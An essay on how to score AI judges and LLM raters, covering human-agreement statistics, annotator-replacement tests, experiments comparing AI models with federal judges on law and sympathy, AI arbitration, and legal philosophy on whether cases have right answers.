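Agreement between humans can be so low that matching it means almost nothing. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tests how well AI systems propose research questions by giving them only papers published before some date, then checking whether later papers took up their questions. A rater reads the later papers' abstracts and decides whether they answered the question, partly addressed it, posed it without resolving it, or did not address it.

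Two humans and five AI models independently rated the same 90 questions. One human was a professional annotation team, which the study treats as a single rater. The other was a non-expert who had helped to create one of the systems under test, but who did not know which system had produced each question. The table gives each rater's kappa with the two humans:

| Rater | Kappa with the non-expert | Kappa with the professional team |
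|---|---|---|
| The other human | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.02 | 0.21 |

All five models match or beat the human baseline when compared with the professional team, none does when compared with the non-expert, and only GPT-4.1 does when the two are averaged. With 90 questions, a rough 95% interval for the human baseline runs from about 0 to 0.3, so the differences between the models and the baseline could easily be due to chance.

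Mao correctly concludes that the four categories are at fault. If two careful readers can't agree on what counts as an answered question, neither is a good standard for an AI.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two most advanced models, gave the same rating to 67 of the 90 questions, for a kappa of 0.60. Researchers sometimes argue that an LLM judge is reliable by showing that other models agree with it, and Mao notes that doing so here would have overstated the judge's reliability threefold. The two models may have applied the definitions more consistently than the humans did, or they may have shared a misreading, and their agreement supports both explanations equally.

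GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo agreed even more, with a kappa of 0.71, but mainly because both rarely used some categories. GPT-4o rated two questions as answered and GPT-4 Turbo rated four, while GPT-4.1 rated 25.

One of Mao's checks did not depend on human ratings and was more informative than any of these comparisons. GPT-4.1 was given the later papers retrieved for a different question, so the correct rating was nearly always "not addressed". It still rated the question as addressed 20% of the time, compared with 74% when it had the right papers. GPT-4.1 can therefore tell relevant papers from irrelevant ones, but it rates questions as addressed too often.

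### Testing whether an AI resembles the humans

Two recent tests replace the informal comparison with a fixed rule. In *Judge's Verdict*, the benchmark in which language models graded answers that three annotators had also graded, Han and colleagues first drop any model whose grades correlate with the humans' average grades at less than 0.80. This left 36 of the 54 models. They then calculate a z-score:

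$$z = \frac{\kappa_{AI} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\kappa_{AI}$ is the model's average kappa with the three annotators, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of annotators. A model counts as "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and as "super-consistent" if $z$ is above 1.

Passing shows that the model agrees with these three annotators about as much as they agree with one another. The range of scores that pass depends on $\sigma$, which comes from only three pairs of people. The range is wide if one annotator is erratic, but if the three pairs happen to have nearly identical kappas, it is so narrow that a model can fail by a trivial margin. The cutoff also matters, since 23 models count as human-like at 1, but 12 do at 0.5 and 33 do at 1.96.

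The published scores also seem inconsistent with the reported human average. Han and colleagues give that average as 0.801, but a Qwen model with a kappa of 0.780 received a z-score of −0.04, which would put the average at about 0.78. They explain that the human average varies with the model in the group, although their formula for it uses only the human pairs. Just five of the 27 models in their top tier have a kappa above 0.801.

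Resembling humans is also a strange target if the humans make many mistakes. An AI that was always right could agree with them too often to count as human-like. Han and colleagues don't penalize such a model, because they also put super-consistent models in their top tier, but a model that has learned the annotators' most common mistakes could get the same z-score.

### Testing whether an AI can replace an annotator

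Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that compares the AI with each human separately. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 cases, and works like this:

1. Set one annotator aside. On each case, measure how well the AI's verdict matches the remaining annotators' verdicts, and how well the absent annotator's verdict matches them.
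2. Calculate the share of cases on which the AI does at least as well as the absent annotator, $\rho_{AI}$, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the AI, $\rho_H$. Ties count toward both.
3. The AI beats that annotator if $\rho_{AI}$ is significantly higher than $\rho_H - \varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the fact that AI is cheaper.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The AI passes if it beats at least half of them.

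Calderon and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. An AI can therefore pass while being a somewhat worse match than the people it would replace. If it does better than an expert on 10% of cases, worse on 25% and ties on the rest, $\rho_{AI}$ is 0.75 and $\rho_H$ is 0.90. The gap of 0.15 is within the 0.2 allowed for experts, so the AI would count as beating that expert given several hundred cases. Accepting that gap may be sensible for someone who needs cheap labels, but passing the test doesn't show that the AI is as good as an expert.

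The test is still stricter than the informal comparison. On MT-Bench, a dataset in which experts chose the better of two AI conversations, GPT-4o matched the majority label 68% of the time, while pairs of experts agreed 66% of the time. By that comparison GPT-4o appeared to be at human level, but in the test it did not beat any of the three experts. The dataset is small, so a lack of statistical power may be part of the reason. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test under some prompting method.

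Calderon and colleagues also prove that, when the verdicts are categories, an AI would get the best possible score by always predicting the annotators' majority vote. An AI would lose points for giving the correct verdict when most of the annotators were wrong.

In November 2026 they and other researchers published a successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which doesn't require the same people to label every case. The test repeatedly draws three human verdicts per case and replaces one of them with the AI's. It then compares agreement within the mixed panels and the all-human panels using Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for more than two raters. The AI passes if the replacement is unlikely to increase disagreement (one minus alpha) by more than 10%.

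This allowance is larger when the humans disagree more, and when they agree very little, even random verdicts can pass. If a random number generator replaces one of three humans, two of the three pairs agree only by chance, so alpha falls by about two thirds. If the humans' alpha is 0.10, the fall is about 0.07, which is less than the allowance of 0.09. If their alpha is 0.20, the fall is about 0.13, which is more than the allowance of 0.08. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random verdicts never passed when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2.

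Omar and colleagues also provide the best evidence that passing such a test can be associated with accuracy. One of their 20 datasets, CIFAR-10H, consists of photographs whose correct labels are known, and the average human annotator was right on 94% of the images used in the study. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the humans, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. In simulations with 200 cases, 98% of AIs that made fewer random errors than the humans passed, compared with fewer than 5% of those that made more.

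Naming the object in a photograph is close to the ideal case for this kind of test, because people rarely get it wrong and few make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues say that every test that relies on human annotations is limited by bias the AI shares with the humans. In another simulation, they divided the annotators into a larger and a smaller group, each with its own correct answers. An AI that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the panel.

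## What happened when AI was compared with judges on questions of law?

Legal cases seldom have a correct answer that is as independent of human opinion as the correct label for a photograph, but evaluators can compare an AI's verdict both with what judges decide and with what the written law requires. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago Law School, have twice given AI models a case that US federal judges had already decided in an experiment. Both times the leading models followed the law more closely than the judges did, which could make them better or worse judges.

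### A war crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, asked 31 federal judges to decide a simulated appeal adapted from a real case at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They varied whether precedent (earlier rulings on the same legal question) supported the lower court's decision, and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions of the case (a 2×2 design).

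Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' verdicts, but the share of judges who upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants. If judges simply apply the law, precedent should change their verdicts and sympathy should not. Law professors surveyed had predicted that precedent would have the stronger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent, other legal points and policy, but not the defendant's character.

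With only about 15 judges per defendant, a rough 95% interval for the 45-point gap runs from 10 to 80 points. The experiment could also have missed an effect of precedent as large as 20 or 30 points, and the precedent it used was weak. The experiment is therefore better evidence that sympathy affects judges than that precedent doesn't. When 91 students from elite US law schools decided the same appeal, precedent affected their verdicts and sympathy did not.

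In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it responded strongly to precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran then tried various prompts to make it act more like the judges, including telling it to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the AI model Claude drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o would acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant.

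In another prompt, they asked GPT-4o to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and it still followed precedent. This is GPT-4o's clearest failure in the experiment, because whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on one's view of how judges should decide.

A plain agreement score would have hidden most of these findings. Suppose that judges uphold the decision 70% of the time when the defendant is unsympathetic and 30% of the time when the defendant is sympathetic, whatever the precedent, and that an AI always follows precedent:

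| Precedent | Defendant | Judges who uphold | AI's verdict | AI's agreement with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the decision | Unsympathetic | 70% | Uphold | 70% |
| Supports the decision | Sympathetic | 30% | Uphold | 30% |
| Opposes the decision | Unsympathetic | 70% | Overturn | 30% |
| Opposes the decision | Sympathetic | 30% | Overturn | 70% |

The AI agrees with a judge 50% of the time on average, and two judges who see the same version of the case agree 58% of the time. Although the two rates are only eight points apart, the AI and the judges respond to entirely different features of the case. Posner and Saran could detect this because their experiment changed one feature at a time.

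### Which state's law governs a car accident

The second experiment is about choice of law, the doctrine courts use to decide which state's law applies when a dispute involves more than one. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges realistic materials on a car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both parties lived in the other state. The choice mattered because one state's law capped the damages.

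Each judge acted as a court in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming's rule is to apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more open-ended standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. In this case, that standard pointed to the state where both parties lived. Klerman and Spamann also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was the more sympathetic party, which made eight versions.

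Spamann and Klerman found at best weak evidence that the law influenced the judges, and no evidence that sympathy did. Their 2021 draft adds that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require the cap. They mention another surprise in a summary published by Lutzi (2023) as *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought, by Holger Spamann & Daniel M. Klerman*. Judges who were supposed to apply South Dakota's standard tended to apply the law of the accident's location, as if they were in Wyoming.

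In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the same task to GPT-5. Like Klerman and Spamann, they counted a departure from the law as an error. GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its decisions, compared with 52% for the judges. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also followed the law every time, although some other models did not. Posner and Saran warn that a departure is not always lawless, because when the doctrine is a standard, a judge who rejects its most obvious reading may be using the discretion it grants.

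Judges who chose between the two states' laws at random would have followed the law 50% of the time, close to the 52% observed. Consistent biases could produce a similar figure. A judge who always awarded full compensation would follow the law in half of the versions. So would a judge who always applied the law of the accident's location, by being right in every Wyoming version and wrong in every South Dakota one. Klerman and Spamann found signs of both tendencies. The 52% figure therefore doesn't show whether the judges' departures from the law were mostly noise or mostly bias.

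It may also make judges look worse than they are in court. Federal judges usually have law clerks to research a technical question like this one, and they can take longer than 50 minutes. The sample is also small, so a rough 95% interval runs from 40% to 64%.

### Three scores for the same verdicts

GPT-5's verdicts in the car accident case look excellent, mediocre or nearly random, depending on what an evaluator compares them with. The table gives all eight versions equal weight.

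| Reference standard | GPT-5's score | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of another judge on the same version | 52% | Between 50% and about 96% |
| Doctrine, as the researchers read it | 100% | 52% |
| Justice, if it always requires full compensation | 50% | Probably above 50% |
| Justice, if it requires following the published law | 100% | 52% |

The first row is calculated from the other figures. GPT-5 always gave the doctrinal answer and the judges gave it 52% of the time, so GPT-5 would match a randomly chosen judge 52% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.04. An evaluator who had only this score would conclude that GPT-5 can't do the task. Training the model to match the judges better would then teach it to depart from the law.

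The judges' score in that row has a wide range because the 52% figure doesn't show whether they departed from the law in the same versions. If, in each version, 52% of them followed the law, two judges would agree about half the time. If nearly all of them followed it in some versions and nearly none in others, two judges would almost always agree.

Doctrine is a better standard for this task, but it isn't an observable fact, so the researchers had to decide what the law required. That is easy for Wyoming's rule. For South Dakota's standard, the "correct" answer is a legal interpretation, which GPT-5 may have learned from the same textbooks and opinions that lawyers use. GPT-5's perfect score there shows that it reliably gives the conventional answer, but doesn't show whether that answer is right.

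There is no agreed standard of justice to score against, so the last two rows are only illustrations. Suppose a just court would compensate an injured person in full, wherever the accident happened. The law allowed this in only half of the versions, so GPT-5 would score 50%. The judges leaned toward the plaintiff and would probably score higher. If justice instead means treating everyone according to the published law, the ranking would reverse, even though the verdicts would be the same.

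### Discretion or error?

Lawyers have argued for a century over whether judges should do what GPT-5 did. Formalists believe that a judge should only apply the legal rules to the facts. Realists believe that fairness, experience and social context also shape decisions, and many of them think this is good.

Posner leans toward the realists. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as AI does and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument is that judges learn from experience when applying the rules strictly would be unjust. If judges are better at the job than students, an AI that resembles the students lacks something judges have.

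This assumes that whatever experience adds is an improvement. Over the years, judges might also become more confident in their first impressions, or less worried that a higher court will reverse them. The war crimes experiment gives formalists good reason to be suspicious, because the judges did not mention the defendant's character in their written reasons. If they had thought it a proper ground for the decision, they could have defended it openly. A defendant who loses for an unstated reason can't challenge that reason on appeal.

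Posner explains the judges' silence about sympathy by what the lecture called the "paradox of the official story". Judges publicly justify their decisions in formal legal terms, whatever moved them, and AI learns from those justifications. That may well be why GPT-4o took the precedent so seriously. But it only explains why the judges left sympathy out of their opinions. It doesn't show that sympathy was a good reason, because they would have left out a bad reason too.

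The car accident experiment gives the realists only limited support. If judges bend the law to do justice to the people in front of them, they should have favored the more sympathetic party, but Klerman and Spamann found no sign that they did. The judges who applied Wyoming's rule in South Dakota seem more likely to have been following a familiar habit than correcting an injustice. The lean toward full compensation fits the realist account better, since many people would consider it fair for an injured person to recover the whole loss. But it suggests a general preference for plaintiffs rather than sensitivity to the individual case.

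Formalists also value predictability, because people who know what a court will do can plan around it and can often settle disputes without going to court. Kieffaber (2025) argues that a perfectly predictable AI judge would force people to choose between formalism and moralism. Someone who says judges should only apply the text has little reason to reject a machine that does it better, so anyone who still objects probably wants judges to do more than that.

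Posner and Saran doubt there are many cases where strictly applying the rules is desirable and human emotion would get in the way. They also conclude that whether GPT-4o was the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions that legal scholars have failed to resolve for centuries.

The law professor Eugene Volokh proposes a different test that would avoid the dispute. In *Chief Justice Robots*, he argues that if an AI's opinions regularly beat those of human judges in opinion-writing competitions, people should in principle accept it as a judge. The advantage is that an AI could disagree with the human judges and still win if it had the better argument. But a persuasive opinion may not give the real reasons for the decision. The judges in the war crimes experiment wrote about precedent, which had no detectable effect on their verdicts, and Posner doubts that an AI's stated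 reasons are the real ones either.

### Where the doctrine runs out

Scoring an AI against doctrine works only when the doctrine gives an answer. Solum (2026), in *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication*, reproduces the abstract of a paper by Eric Alston and William Lehr, who describe three kinds of case in which doctrine may not give one. In some, social or technological change has created facts the law did not anticipate. In others, everyone agrees on the facts, but the legal standard is too imprecise to decide the case. In the third kind, which they call incommensurability, a judge must weigh considerations that have no common measure. The car accident under Wyoming's rule has none of these difficulties, so GPT-5's 100% score is little evidence of how it would handle them.

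In one insurance dispute, the policy covered "landscaping", but it was unclear whether that included installing an in-ground trampoline. Kevin Newsom, a federal appellate judge, asked an AI model and found its answer helpful, although the case was decided on other grounds.

One argument for asking an AI what a word means is that it was trained on an enormous amount of ordinary writing, so its answers may reflect how ordinary people use the word. Agreement with humans is closer to the right standard for such questions, and also when a court asks what a "reasonable person" would have done. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports on a study in which Christopher Buccafusco, Emily Wenger and Nirav Patel compared chatbots' judgments of reasonableness with people's. The chatbots did well in some areas but also showed worrying trends.

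Two papers give reasons to think an AI could agree with everyone about a word's meaning and still lack the authority to decide a case. Pruss and Allen (2025) argue in *Against AI Jurisprudence* that applying a legal term always involves a value judgment, and that collecting the public's understanding of a word has no democratic legitimacy as a way to decide cases. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) object in *Generative Misinterpretation* that a person or a computer can produce plausible words about a text, but a legitimate legal interpretation requires something more, which supporters of AI interpretation have yet to explain.

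Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, found that language models' interpretations of legal text were unstable and matched human judgments poorly. So GPT-5's perfect consistency on choice of law doesn't show that AI models generally interpret legal texts consistently.

### Rigid in both directions

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI and humans on this question. Its six experiments used short scenarios in which following a legal rule could conflict with doing justice in the particular case. They produced about 50,000 decisions from laypeople, legal professionals (including judges) and three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

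The humans balanced the legal rules and justice. But when the models were instructed to follow the law, they largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and when they were instructed to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules.

This suggests that "formalist" isn't quite the right word for these models. A formalist judge believes judges should apply the law and would resist an instruction to ignore it. These models seem to have based their decisions only on whichever consideration the prompt named. If so, the formalism that Posner and Saran observed may arise partly because a model asked to act as a judge applies only the law.

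Katz and Zamir had slightly more success with prompts than Posner and Saran did. Asking the models to consider sympathy for a party, or to predict what judges would decide, made them somewhat less formalist, but they remained far more rigid than the humans. The two studies seem to conflict on precedent. It strongly affected GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, but in Katz and Zamir's scenarios it had little effect on the models, though it affected the humans. Perhaps the rules in those scenarios were clear enough that the models would have followed them without precedent.

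The models' decisions also varied far less than the humans'. Katz and Zamir generally regard consistency as a virtue, but they also discuss its drawbacks. The car accident case illustrates one. When judges disagree about a doctrine, some litigants get the wrong result and others the right one, and the conflict gives higher courts a reason to step in. If every court used the same model and it misread the doctrine, every such litigant would get the same wrong result, and no conflicting decision would draw attention to the error.

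The right comparison for disagreement between judges is disagreement between models, not variation among one model's answers. A thousand answers from one model are more like one judge deciding the same case a thousand times than like a thousand judges each deciding it once.

### Models that contradict each other

Models can disagree enormously with each other. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment with Matthew Krzus on efficient breach. Suppose a company has promised to sell its goods to one buyer and then gets a better offer from another. Should it break the first contract if it can pay the original buyer enough to leave them no worse off and still come out ahead? The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes thought a contractual duty means only that you must pay damages if you break the contract. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that deliberately breaking a promise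 wrongs the other party in a way that damages can't repair.

Rizner and Krzus collected 158,388 pieces of advice on this question from five AI models. All five correctly calculated that breach became profitable at about $2,001. What they recommended was another matter:

| Model | Advised breach (baseline) | Advised breach (as the client's attorney) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3% | 50.3% |
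| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9% | 28.3% |

In the baseline condition, two answers from GPT-5 to the same question would always match, and two from Claude Opus 4.1 would match at least 92% of the time on average. One answer from each model would match only 3.9% of the time. A noise audit of either model alone would find almost no noise and miss the disagreement between them.

Telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 more willing to recommend breach and Gemini 2.5 Pro less willing. The models recommended breach more often, by 8.9 percentage points on average, when the contract specified in advance what a party would owe for breaking it. Earlier experiments had found the same tendency in people.

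The study is narrower than its number of decisions suggests, because they were all variations on one textbook question. The models were also advising a client, and a model that tells a company to break its contract might still order it to pay damages if asked to judge the case. Rizner works for Filevine, which sells legal software that uses AI. Still, a 96-point difference between models that agree on all the arithmetic is too large for these caveats to explain. Rizner and Krzus suspect that it reflects different normative guardrails, in which case choosing a model would also mean choosing a philosophy of contract.

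Models also differ on moral questions. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, reproduces the abstract of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, who gave models the trolley problem and similar dilemmas as a test of legal decision-making. GPT-4 chose the option with the best consequences and essentially ignored an instruction to decide by moral duties instead. OpenAI's o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but did not balance duties against consequences when asked to. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human participants. o3-mini's failure to balance fits Katz and Zamir's results, but GPT-4's failure to change its approach does not, so models probably also differ in how well they follow such instructions.

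### AI arbitrators

Posner expects AI to gain ground in private arbitration before the courts. The American Arbitration Association already has an AI arbitrator. According to Feiner (2026), in *All rise for JudgeGPT*, it handles only disputes that the parties argue entirely through documents, and a human is involved at every stage. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) promotes automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and very cheap, though its title makes clear that its writers have an interest in selling it.

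Arbitration avoids some of the objections to AI judges, because the parties choose their adjudicator by contract. If both want a strict formalist, they can choose one. Rizner and Krzus suggest that parties who expect AI to help decide their disputes name a "model of record" in advance. That would make the outcome more predictable, but it would also favor whoever drafts the contract. A company that expects to break its contracts could test several models and name the one that rules most leniently on breach, and a customer who signs the standard terms would be unlikely to notice.

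Having a human at every stage protects the parties, but if that person sees the AI's draft first, their agreement is weak evidence that the AI decides well. A noise audit in which arbitrators decided the same files without seeing the draft would be a better check. When the AI and the arbitrators differed, someone would still have to decide whether to judge who was right by the arbitrators' verdicts, the terms of the contract or the fairness of the result.

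## What should count as the right decision?

An evaluator can score an adjudicator by other people's verdicts, by the rules or by the fairness of the result. Which standard to use depends on whether the case has a right answer independent of anyone's decision. The political philosopher John Rawls drew the relevant distinctions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

What Rawls calls perfect procedural justice has an independent standard for a fair result and a procedure that is sure to produce it. For example, a cake will be divided equally if the person who cuts it takes the last slice. Imperfect procedural justice has an independent standard but no procedure that always meets it. A criminal trial should convict defendants only if they committed the crime, yet even a careful trial sometimes convicts an innocent person. Pure procedural justice has no independent standard. If people freely make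 fair bets and nobody cheats, the resulting division of money is fair because of how it came about.

A visa lottery is close to pure procedural justice. If an AI reran the draw, it would pick almost entirely different winners and agree with the official draw about as often as chance predicts. Neither draw would be wrong as long as every applicant had the same chance. In a criminal trial, however, the verdict can be wrong about what the defendant did, so an AI that matched past verdicts perfectly would repeat the wrongful convictions.

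Many official decisions involve both questions of fact and questions of interpretation. An asylum claim depends partly on what would happen to the applicant at home, which is a matter of fact even if nobody at the hearing knows it. It also depends on whether the danger amounts to a "well-founded fear" of persecution, a phrase that two careful officers can interpret differently.

### A final decision can still be wrong

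The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in *The Concept of Law* (1961) why a decision that nobody can overturn can still be mistaken. Hart imagines a game whose players at first keep score themselves and later appoint an official scorer. The scorer's rulings are final, so they determine the official score. But the scorer is still supposed to apply the same scoring rule the players used, and can apply it wrongly.

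Hart contrasts this with a game called "scorer's discretion", in which the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says. In that game the scorer can't make a mistake, and players can only predict the next ruling.

An evaluator who treats agreement with a final decision as accuracy assumes that there is no independent standard by which the decision could be wrong. The tumor board's decisions in the radiotherapy study were final, but they could still have been wrong.

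Hart also thought a game could tolerate only so many wrong rulings. If the scorer ignores the rule often enough and everyone accepts the rulings, the players are no longer playing the same game. Similarly, when an institution's practice has moved away from its written rules, it may be unclear which of the two an AI should follow.

### Do hard cases have right answers?

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, argued that even hard legal cases nearly always have a right answer. One of his examples was the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer*. Elmer Palmer had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will, and the statute on wills made no exception for murderers. Two judges dissented, but the majority refused to let Palmer inherit because nobody should profit from their own wrong.

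Dworkin thought the law includes principles like this one as well as written rules. He held that the right decision follows from the set of principles that best fits and justifies the legal system's past decisions. An ordinary judge may not be able to work that out, so Dworkin imagined a judge with superhuman abilities, Hercules, who could.

Hart thought the law sometimes gives no single right answer. General words have a clear core and an uncertain fringe. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it may not settle whether a child can drive a toy one there. In the fringe a judge has to choose, and neither choice is a legal mistake. A further objection is that even Hercules might find two sets of principles, one that fits more past decisions and another that justifies them better. Dworkin accepted that ties were possible but thought they would be very rare in a developed legal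 system.

Hart's position seems more plausible for some of the decisions that AI might make, since it is hard to believe that a sentence of 60 months can be right and one of 61 months wrong. If he is right, there may be no error to find when two verdicts conflict. Dworkin's thesis implies that at least one of them is an error, but he never claimed that anyone could prove the right answer to everyone's satisfaction. His thesis is therefore little help to an evaluator even if it is true, because evaluators have no ideal judge like his Hercules to supply the right answers.

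### Two tests for choosing a standard

Resnick and colleagues make the philosophical question practical with two tests. The first is whether each case has an objectively correct verdict. The second, which they call equanimity, is whether an error does as much harm on a borderline case as on an obvious one.

| Is there an objective truth? | Is an error equally harmful on clear and borderline cases? | What to score the AI against |
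|---|---|---|
| No | Either | Each human's verdicts separately, then average the scores |
| Yes | No | The same, as a practical compromise |
| Yes, and the evaluator can find it out | Yes | The truth, at least for a sample of cases |
| Yes, but the evaluator can't find it out | Yes | No method has a theoretical justification |

Scoring an AI against one human at a time automatically penalizes some errors more than others. Suppose 90% of people would say a comment breaks a platform's rules. An AI that flags it will agree with a random person 90% of the time, and an AI that doesn't will agree 10% of the time, so failing to flag it lowers the agreement rate by 80 percentage points. If only 60% of people would say the comment breaks the rules, the same mistake lowers the rate by 20 points.

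That is sensible when breaking the rules is a matter of degree. It is riskier in the second row of the table, where there is a correct answer. If 90% of radiologists overlook the same kind of tumor, an AI that correctly finds one loses those 80 points. Resnick and colleagues recommend this method there because evaluators can calculate it directly from individual verdicts, and they acknowledge other ways of weighing the harm.

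The answer to the second test also depends on whose harm counts. A missed tumor is equally bad for the patient whether or not it was easy to see, but the hospital may face a greater legal risk if 90% of radiologists would have caught it. The same AI reading the same scans could therefore need one standard for the patient and another for the hospital.

Resnick and colleagues consider the last row of the table uncommon. They argue that when nobody can observe the truth, it is usually because the concept is subjective, and that obvious errors rarely do the same harm as borderline ones. But asylum seems to belong in that row, at least on questions of fact. Whether an applicant would be persecuted at home has a true answer that officials seldom learn, and being sent back to persecution is just as bad for someone whose claim looked doubtful. Criminal guilt is similar. These decisions may be a small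 share of the tasks that AI developers evaluate, but they are among the most important.

### Cases with more than one reasonable verdict

A case is indeterminate when more than one verdict is reasonable under the rules given. Evaluators usually hide this indeterminacy by making each person pick a single verdict, which is called forced choice. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) propose asking each person to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, which gives that person's response set.

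Forcing people to choose one label loses information that collecting more such labels can't restore. Suppose 60 of 100 people label a comment harmful and 40 label it harmless. Each person might think the other label is plainly wrong, or all 100 might think both labels are defensible and have picked one only because they had to. The labels are identical in both cases, even though people have a real dispute only in the first.

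People and language models may also have different habits when both answers seem reasonable. The table uses an invented example to show how this can affect an evaluation. Humans label 100 comments, 30 of which could reasonably be called either "harmful" or "harmless". When forced to choose, the humans always label those 30 "harmless". LLM judge A always labels them "harmful" but makes no mistakes on the other 70. Judge B always labels them "harmless", as the humans do, but gets 20 of the other 70 wrong.

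| | Comments | Judge A matches the humans | Judge B matches the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Clearly harmless | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Either label is reasonable | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Agreement under forced choice | | 70% | 80% |
| Share of verdicts that are reasonable | | 100% | 80% |

An evaluator who used forced choice would select judge B, although all of its extra agreement comes from comments on which agreement doesn't matter.

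Guerdan and colleagues tested how much difference this makes with 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial language models. The usual methods selected LLM judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. The gap was usually smaller, but an evaluator who has only forced choices can't tell how large it is for a new task.

With response sets, the evaluator can calculate what share of people consider each verdict reasonable, do the same for the LLM judge's answers, and measure how far apart the two are. The score then no longer depends on how the humans break ties. The evaluator can also set a policy openly. A platform that wants to remove anything a reasonable person could call harmful would remove 60 of the 100 comments in the example, while the humans' forced choices would have identified only 30.

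With response sets, someone who wants to finish quickly can mark every verdict as reasonable, and people may disagree about what is reasonable just as they disagree about what is right. If granting and refusing an application are both reasonable, the evaluator shouldn't count either as an error. But the official can't do both, and the institution still needs a way to treat similar applicants alike.

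It is often better to make the rules precise enough that only one verdict is reasonable. This works when the disagreement comes from a gap in the instructions, such as a policy on insults that doesn't mention sarcasm. It works less well when people understand the instructions the same way and still disagree.

### Reasonable pluralism

Rawls called lasting disagreement of that second kind "reasonable pluralism" in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He was writing about moral and religious outlooks, but his explanation applies more widely. People can disagree without being careless or biased because evidence can be complex, concepts can be vague, people can agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently, and their experiences shape how they judge.

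Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, use the same phrase for disagreements between experts who assess AI answers about the news. They turn the experts' standards into written rules and build an LLM judge to apply them. When two experts disagree about an answer, a more senior one normally settles it. If the same disagreement keeps coming up, the researchers treat it as a sign that a rule is unclear and revise the rule.

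Some disagreements remain because the experts differ at a deeper level. Goldfarb and colleagues pass these to a larger group that uses the same guidelines and takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

The vote produces an answer but discards the disagreement the researchers had just recognized. If "neutral" wins by four votes to three, an LLM judge that sides with the three is penalized as much as one that makes an obvious mistake. Goldfarb and colleagues report that their judge achieved an F1 of 0.86 against the experts' consensus on whether answers were neutral, while the experts' agreement with one another, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72. Neither figure measures how many of the judge's errors matched the views of some experts. The researchers could record the size of the split beside the winning label with almost no extra work.

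### What happened afterwards

Some decisions have outcomes that anyone can observe, such as whether a forecast comes true or a fraud investigation finds fraud. When evaluators can get these outcomes, they don't need to rely on another person's opinion of the case.

Bail is the best-known legal example. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, quotes a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that compared New York City judges' decisions with an algorithm's. The algorithm could have reduced crime by 14.4% to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduced the jail rate by 18.5% to 41.9% without increasing crime.

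These figures are estimates because of the selective labels problem, which arises when an earlier decision determines which outcomes can be seen. Researchers can see whether released defendants reoffended, but not whether jailed defendants would have done so if released.

Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 14 of them reoffend. An AI would also release 70, but it would jail 10 whom the judge released, 6 of whom reoffended, and release 10 whom the judge jailed. The other 60 releases are the same, and 8 of those people reoffended. The AI's total would therefore be 8 plus however many of the 10 defendants the judge jailed would have reoffended if released. That could be anywhere from 8 to 18, compared with 14 for the judge.

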